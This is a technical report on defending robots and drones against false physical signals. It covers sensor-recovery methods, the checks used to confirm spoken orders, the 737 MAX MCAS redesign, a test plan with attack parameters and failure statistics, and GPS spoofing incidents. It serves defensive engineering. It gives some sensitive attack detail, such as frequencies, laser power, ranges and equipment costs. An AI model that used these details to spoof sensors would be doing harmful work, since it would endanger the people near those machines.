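Ignoring sensors that still work can cause errors and delays. In one trial, a drone using LQR-O climbed to 18 m instead of the intended 10 m because it had no measurement of its true height. With one type of sensor under attack, LQR-O lengthened missions by 14.5% and DeLorean by 2.4%. Recoveries that followed false alarms also delayed missions, by about 1% with DeLorean and more than 10% with simpler ways of identifying the attacked sensor.

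DeLorean's tests assumed no obstacles in the vehicle's path. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) added obstacles to the tests, along with limits such as a minimum height and a permitted area. Under attacks with large false values, DeLorean recovered in only about 46% of missions, and four other earlier methods did no better. Their new method, SpecGuard, recovered in 92%. They trained its controller in simulation with a reward based on how well the vehicle kept to the limits, so it learned to avoid obstacles during recovery as well as to stay upright. When attacks were meant to make the vehicle break a limit, it still did so in 13.5% of cases, but had no collisions.

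They also ran 20 missions on a real drone and 20 on a real rover. Recovery succeeded in 90% of the drone missions and 100% of the rover missions. Without recovery, the rover hit an obstacle five seconds after the attack on its gyroscope began. These results cover attacks on one sensor at a time, and a recovery counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 5 m of its target. In a warehouse, a robot 5 m from its target could be in the wrong aisle, so the company would have to measure success by the free space its own robot has.

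Recovery must also finish before the system becomes unsafe. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates attacks on every part of a temperature system at once. The temperature stayed within its safe range when recovery was fast enough, but left it when one part took too long. After a successful recovery, the system needed up to three seconds to regain enough margin to withstand another round of attacks. A test with a single attack would not reveal this need for time between attacks.

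### Confirming a spoken order

A spoken order needs a confirmation that the same false signal can't also provide. The warehouse has four obvious choices.

| Confirmation | Can an injected recording pass? | Can a synthetic voice pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | Yes, if it contains the PIN | Yes, if the attacker knows or guesses the PIN |
| Voice match | Yes, if the recording is of an authorized worker | Yes, if it is similar enough |
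| Random question | Only by a lucky guess | Yes, if the attacker learns the question and knows the answer |
| Approval on a second device | No | No |

A recording of a worker giving the order and the PIN passes both the PIN check and the voice match, so the two together may still amount to one confirmation. Requiring the PIN for more orders can weaken it. Sugawara and colleagues point out that each use is another chance to overhear the PIN, and that people often use the same PIN for several services.

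The voice match should at least cover the whole order. The phones in the laser tests checked only the wake word. Checking every word makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still splice sounds from other recordings of the same voice into new orders.

A random question stops an attacker from using a recording made beforehand, but it is less effective against one who can hear the question, because a program can produce the answer in a synthetic voice within seconds. An attacker outside a closed window may not hear the question, though Sugawara and colleagues mention that a laser can pick up speech from the vibrations of the glass. A better check shows a new two-digit number on a small screen at the gate and asks the worker to read it aloud. Someone who can't see the screen has a 1% chance of guessing each number, or about 3% in three attempts. A correct answer shows that the speaker can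 see the screen, but doesn't show whether they are allowed in.

Approval on a second device is the strongest of the four because the answer doesn't pass through the microphone. Some phone assistants already require the owner to unlock the phone before they carry out an order such as opening the front door. The handset should name the action, as in "Open the loading gate?", and the approval should expire after a few seconds. This method can still fail if somebody steals an unlocked handset, or if workers get so many requests that they approve them without looking.

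The gate's own controller should enforce both confirmations. If the gate opens whenever the robot sends a command, a false order that gets through the robot's software still opens it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen without such limits, even when nobody is attacking. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, describes the faults and the redesign.

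The aircraft had a function called MCAS that tilted the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor, and in both accidents a false reading from that sensor activated it.

On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. Its wiring was intact, and the aircraft's electronics check only the electrical circuit, so they label such readings "valid".

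MCAS's action was also too powerful for the evidence behind it. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer with the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

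The redesign changed both the evidence and the action:

- The software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches off MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight.
- If the sensors agree, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. This reduces the effect of a small oscillation in one sensor.
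- MCAS can act once each time the angle becomes high, and moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5°. It can't act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.
- A separate limit stops the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column.

Boeing based the 5.5° limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, they would still agree, so the limits on movement matter even with the comparison in place.

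Switching MCAS off is an acceptable fallback when the sensors disagree, because the function mainly makes the control column feel heavier in situations the aircraft doesn't normally enter.

The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The original design had assumed the crew would react promptly. According to Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The warehouse robot would travel 15 m in 10 seconds.

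Several of these changes would also suit a robot with a VLA model. The robot can compare readings before the model uses them, and limit the total effect of an unconfirmed reading as well as the size of each step. For example, it could change course by at most 10° in total based on the gyroscope alone, until the camera finds a landmark. One approval should open the gate only once, even if the model keeps sending the command.

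The 5.5° comparison is harder to copy with cameras. Two angles have a simple difference, but two images can differ in thousands of harmless ways and still share a serious error, for example if both miss a person. Running two copies of the same model doesn't solve this, since both may make the same mistake. The robot also can't keep driving without its VLA model the way the aircraft can keep flying without MCAS, so it needs a separate, simpler controller that can at least bring it to a safe stop. Limits on speed and on the gate are easier to carry over, because they work the same way whatever image the model acted on.

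## Testing the design and ranking the risks that remain

The warehouse robot now has better covers and filters, reading checks, and rules about which actions need confirmation. To show that this design works, the company has to send false signals to the finished robot and see whether any causes a harmful action. Some risks will remain, and the company has to decide which to reduce first.

### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

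Accuracy tests use only the signals a sensor is meant to measure, so a microphone that registers laser light as speech can still pass them.

Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) tests expose a product to radio waves, but only at set frequencies and strengths, and they leave out sound and light. Engineers may also check only whether the product stops working, so they could miss a robot that opens the gate on a false order, because it would appear to be working normally.

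Both tests use signals chosen in advance, but an attacker looks for the worst one. A gyroscope that resonates at 20,000 Hz and amplifies the movement 1,000 times responds strongly only over a band about 20 Hz wide (20,000/1,000), so a test in steps of 100 Hz has a one in five chance of hitting it.

### A test plan for the finished robot

The ranges below are for the invented robot. Another product needs its own ranges, based on the length of its wires and the resonances of its parts.

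| Sensor | Unintended signals to try | What to vary | Harmful action to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone array | Ultrasound of varying strength, laser light, radio waves, interference through the charging cable | Ultrasound from 20,000 to 100,000 Hz; light from 450 to 1,500 nm; the number of microphones lit | The gate opens, or the robot ignores a spoken "stop" |
| IMU | Sound and ultrasound through the air, the floor and the robot's own loudspeaker | 1,000 to 40,000 Hz, in steps of 10 Hz or less | The robot leaves its path by more than 50 cm |
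| Wheel encoders | Magnets, radio waves | Distance of the magnet; radio from 10 to 8,000 MHz | The robot exceeds its speed limit |
| Camera | Steady and flickering light, sound, radio waves near the data cable | Brightness, color, flicker rate and exposure time | The robot drives toward a mannequin |
| Laser distance sensor | Pulses at random times, and a device that answers or repeats the sensor's own pulses | Delay and strength of the false pulse | The robot brakes too late for a mannequin |

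Engineers can test a bare part first to find the frequencies it responds to, but they need the finished robot to find out what those frequencies do. Analog Devices, which makes accelerometers, gave one reason in its 2017 reply to the *WALNUT* findings. Sound makes the whole circuit board vibrate, and this can shake the chip far more than the sound that strikes the chip directly. If the board moves by a distance d at frequency f, its peak acceleration is

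a = Q · d · (2πf)²

where Q is the factor by which the board's own resonance enlarges the movement. The board's bending is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the distance between the board's mounting points, so halving that distance cuts it to a sixteenth.

Analog Devices suggests that the size and mounting of the researchers' test boards could explain some of the false readings. If so, the published figures may overstate the danger for a well-mounted chip and understate it for a badly mounted one. The robot's maker can't tell which applies without measuring the effect on its own robot.

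The main result of each trial is whether the harmful action happened. The engineers should also log the raw readings, the alarms and the fallback to see which protection worked. If the gate stayed closed only because of the badge reader and the handset, the microphones still accept false orders. Repeating some trials with the software checks switched off shows how much protection the hardware provides by itself.

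Some trials should contain no false signal, because a robot that refused every order would pass all the others. Simulation can help engineers choose which signals to test but can't replace physical trials, since robot models that withstood simulated camera disturbances mostly failed on a real arm. Strong lasers can injure eyes, and radio transmissions can disturb other equipment, so the trials belong in a closed, shielded room.

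The engineers should repeat the affected trials after any change to the hardware or software.

### Reporting the result

Nobody can check a claim such as "the robot resists lasers". A useful report gives:

- the number of robots tested, with their hardware and software versions
- the number of trials and failures at each setting
- the distance, and the strength of the signal where it reached the sensor
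- the settings that the testers tried, and how they chose them
- what the testers knew about the defenses, and whether they could watch the robot and adjust the signal
- the action that counted as a failure.

A defense that passes one test can fail another if the testers know more about it. PyCRA, the check that briefly switches off a sensor's own signal, failed against researchers who knew how it worked. A test by people who don't know the defenses is evidence only about accidents and unprepared attackers.

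The report should also show how much margin the robot has, because a pass at one signal strength doesn't show whether the robot would fail at a slightly higher one. Testers can raise the strength until the harmful action happens or their equipment reaches its limit. If a false order first gets through at 600 milliwatts of laser light, a buyer can compare that with the 60 milliwatts that was enough for every product in the 2020 tests.

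### What ten trials without a failure show

If the robot fails in a share p of all trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the gate has no failures in ten trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence (p = 1 − 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.26), which means it might open for one false order in four.

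| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a 1% success rate per attempt can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the robot stops accepting gate orders after three failed attempts, that chance is about 3%.

The calculation holds only if every trial has the same chance of failure, which isn't true when the testers change the frequency each time. Suppose the robot fails half the time at one frequency out of 100 and never at the other 99. If the testers run one trial at each frequency, they have a 50% chance of seeing no failures. The average failure rate is only 0.5%, but an attacker who knows the bad frequency succeeds half the time. The testers should therefore search a wide range of settings first, then run their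 repeated trials at the worst ones. They should also use more than one robot, because a hundred trials on a single robot can't reveal differences in assembly.

### Comparing how practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues grade published attacks on four measures: the knowledge required, the range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Knowledge is whether the attacker needs details of the sensor, such as its resonant frequency. Range runs from at most 10 cm to more than 10 m, and cost from more than $10,000 to less than $100. The equipment can be a fixed installation, backpack-sized or hand-held. The table summarizes their findings, with some details from the original experiments.

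| Signal and target | Knowledge of the sensor | Longest range shown | Cost of equipment | Size of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at a microphone | None | About 20 m | Mostly low | Often portable, less so at long range |
| Sound at a motion sensor | Its resonant frequency | 7.7 m | Varies | Often bulky, because of the amplifier |
| Laser at a camera | None | More than 10 m | Under $100 in some tests | Hand-held, but often fixed for steady aim |
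| Laser at a microphone | Position of the port | 110 m | Moderate | Fixed at long range |
| Radio waves at wiring | Frequencies that the wiring picks up | Often 10 cm or less, but 6 m for a temperature sensor | Mostly high | Mostly bulky |
| Interference through a cable | Frequencies that affect the circuits | More than 10 m | Varies | Varies |

The 20 m result for ultrasound is well beyond the several meters in the experiments described earlier, so the warehouse can't assume that an attacker must be near the robot. Xiao and colleagues give a range of 25 m for lasers aimed at microphones, although the original experiments reached 110 m in a corridor. Both laser distances fall in Xiao and colleagues' highest class.

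These measures rank the risks imperfectly. An attack that works only within 10 cm is almost impossible on a flying drone, but the short range is no obstacle on a robot that visitors can touch. Needing to know a sensor model's resonant frequency may also stop being an obstacle once somebody publishes it.

None of the four measures includes harm, which depends on the robot's design. Combining them with the actions and fallbacks chosen earlier gives this order for the warehouse robot:

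1. Light at the camera and the distance sensor. Blinding a camera is cheap, needs no knowledge of the sensor and works from far away. If the robot fails to slow down, it can injure someone. False laser pulses, which Xiao and colleagues don't grade, belong here too because they can hide a person.
2. Sound at the IMU. The attacker needs to know the sensor model and stand fairly close, but can push the robot off course without raising an alarm.
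3. Laser light or ultrasound at the microphones. These attacks are practical, but the gate now also needs a badge and a handset. A missed "stop" does less harm because the robot has a physical stop button.
4. Interference through the charging cable. It can affect several sensors at once, but only at the dock, where the robot stands still.
5. Radio waves at the wiring. Most demonstrations needed expensive equipment close to the target.

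If the gate opened on a spoken order alone, the microphones would rank first. The company should redo the ranking after the tests, because a weakness in the finished robot may matter more than the general pattern.

### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

Experimenters often keep the target still, put the source close to it and study an identical device beforehand. These conditions may make an attack look more practical than it is. An attacker in the warehouse would have to deal with a moving robot, background noise and workers who might notice a loudspeaker or a tripod.

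However, much laboratory equipment does more than the attack requires. Many attacks on motion sensors use a single tone, which a smartphone can generate, so they don't need a full signal generator. Xiao and colleagues also propose phone-sized radio transmitters, amplifiers built for one range of frequencies, and arrays that concentrate the signal on the target. These are suggestions for research, not measured reductions in price or size. Cheap equipment can be enough for some attacks. The small device that corrupted camera images cost less than $40, though it worked only within centimeters.

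The first argument is a reason to doubt that a published attack would work in the warehouse tomorrow. The second matters more over the robot's lifetime, because the robot may keep the same microphones and IMU for ten years. If the company can't replace a part later, it makes sense to require a larger margin than is needed against today's portable equipment.

### Satellite navigation as evidence from outside the laboratory

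Aviation provides the clearest evidence that people spoof sensors in the real world. A GPS receiver calculates its position from radio signals sent by satellites more than 20,000 km away. The signals arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Armed forces use false signals to mislead missiles and drones, and nearby passenger aircraft receive them too.

In 2026 an aircraft carrying the British defense secretary over Estonia suddenly appeared to be 300 km away in Russia, flying over a lake at 11 km/h, according to Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*. More than a hundred other aircraft in the area broadcast wrong positions the same day. A simple limit on changes in position would flag such a jump.

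Several organizations count such cases, but they count different things. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a figure from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites one from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Latvia's air traffic service supplied the numbers in bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). The figures in A Gazeta come from SkAI Data Services, a company that tracks GPS interference.

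| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Spoofing incidents | 2025 | About 6,000 |
| ICAO | Reports of spoofing | January 2023 to September 2024 | 10,497 |
| Latvia's air traffic service | GPS interference of any kind | 2025 | 1,276, up from 26 in 2022 |
| SkAI | Spoofing cases in the Baltic region | 2025 | 59,447, up from 17,243 in 2024 |
| SkAI | Flights with spoofing in the Persian Gulf | March 2026 | 5,381, up from 99 in February |

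The jump in the Gulf followed the start of the war with Iran. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, says reported spoofing rose 193% worldwide between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming rose 67%. But Latvia recorded 510 cases of interference from January to May 2026, 4.5% fewer than a year earlier.

RNT Foundation quotes an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times as often as it is reported. Multiplying EASA's figure by 50 would give about 300,000 cases a year, or 820 a day. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) gives an estimate by SkAI's founder of about 900 affected flights a day, including those affected by jamming. The two estimates measure different things, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

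The consequences so far have mostly been disruption. Spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a summary by the US government's auditor, GAO. Pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance. Interference can also be accidental, as in 2012, when a passing truck driver disrupted a GPS system at Newark Airport.

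On 14 May 2026, four people died when an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, according to the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026). Since this was jamming, the crash is not evidence of harm from spoofing.

IATA and Latvia's civil aviation agency say that backup systems keep flights safe, but pilots describe a danger that this leaves out. A false position can make an aircraft's ground warning system call "Pull up!" at a safe altitude, and Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt he fears that crews will stop trusting such warnings. According to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a working group of pilots, controllers, regulators and manufacturers called the danger "extremely significant" in 2024. The safety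 record supports IATA and the Latvian agency for now, but each false alarm weakens a backup that depends on a pilot's judgment.

These cases show that people will spoof a sensor on a large scale when they have a motive and the equipment, and that bystanders can receive the false signal. They are weaker evidence about microphones or motion sensors, because GPS spoofing uses the kind of signal the receiver is meant to accept, and one transmitter can affect a large area.

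The studies cited so far on microphones, cameras and motion sensors describe experiments. They include no confirmed attack on a product in ordinary use, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

Aircraft broadcast their positions, so a company can detect many false positions from the ground. Even so, GAO found that the US regulator lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after somebody reports it. A warehouse robot doesn't broadcast its position, and if sound made it swerve, a technician would probably record a faulty IMU and replace it. The warehouse can avoid this mistake by keeping raw sensor data from every unexplained stop or swerve.

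### What suppliers and regulators ask for

In March 2017 the US government issued an alert about the accelerometer flaws that Trippel and colleagues had reported. CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017) lists 20 parts that may have the flaws, from five manufacturers. Four of the manufacturers (Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices) confirmed the flaws. According to the alert, in the worst case an attacker could gain some control over a device that relies mainly on "unvalidated sensor data". The alert did not set a limit for products to meet or a test for them to pass.

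The suppliers left much of the work to the companies that buy their chips. InvenSense said its newer sensors responded less to vibration, but designers of critical devices should address deliberate interference themselves. Analog Devices recommended stiffer mounting, damping and filters. It also said a very strong vibration would push the reading out of range and trigger the system's own protection. That protection would not help against the steady false values that a clipped amplifier can produce, which may be well within range.

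Analog Devices also said that its datasheets give each accelerometer's resonant frequencies, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that datasheets typically omit responses to kinds of physical signal the sensor isn't meant to measure. Both can be true, because a resonant frequency helps an engineer decide which frequencies to test but doesn't show how large a false reading a given sound will cause. A buyer should ask for the largest false reading on each axis at a stated sound level.

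Feng and colleagues describe two safety standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics in general and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, as aimed at random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Calculations for random failures can mislead when someone causes the failure on purpose. If each of two encoders has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. But an attacker who can reach both with one source of interference can make them fail together at any time.

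Feng and colleagues also describe ISO/TS 15066, which sets limits on the force, pressure and energy of contact between robots and people. These limits still protect people when a sensor gives a false reading, as long as the robot can stay within the limits without that sensor. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions. Feng and colleagues see it as a move away from treating accidents and attacks as separate fields.

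An international treaty also covers radio. EconoTimes notes that the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union require member states to prevent harmful interference. That duty falls on governments rather than robot makers, and it doesn't cover sound or laser light.

None of these documents settles whether EU and US rules for AI, machinery, vehicles or medical devices cover false physical signals. The company has to check the rules that apply where it sells the robot. Searching them for "laser" or "ultrasound" isn't enough, because a general duty to protect against foreseeable interference or deliberate attack could apply without naming any signal. Under such a rule, one manufacturer might test the finished robot with lasers and another might only write a risk assessment, so a buyer who sees a certificate should still ask for the test report.
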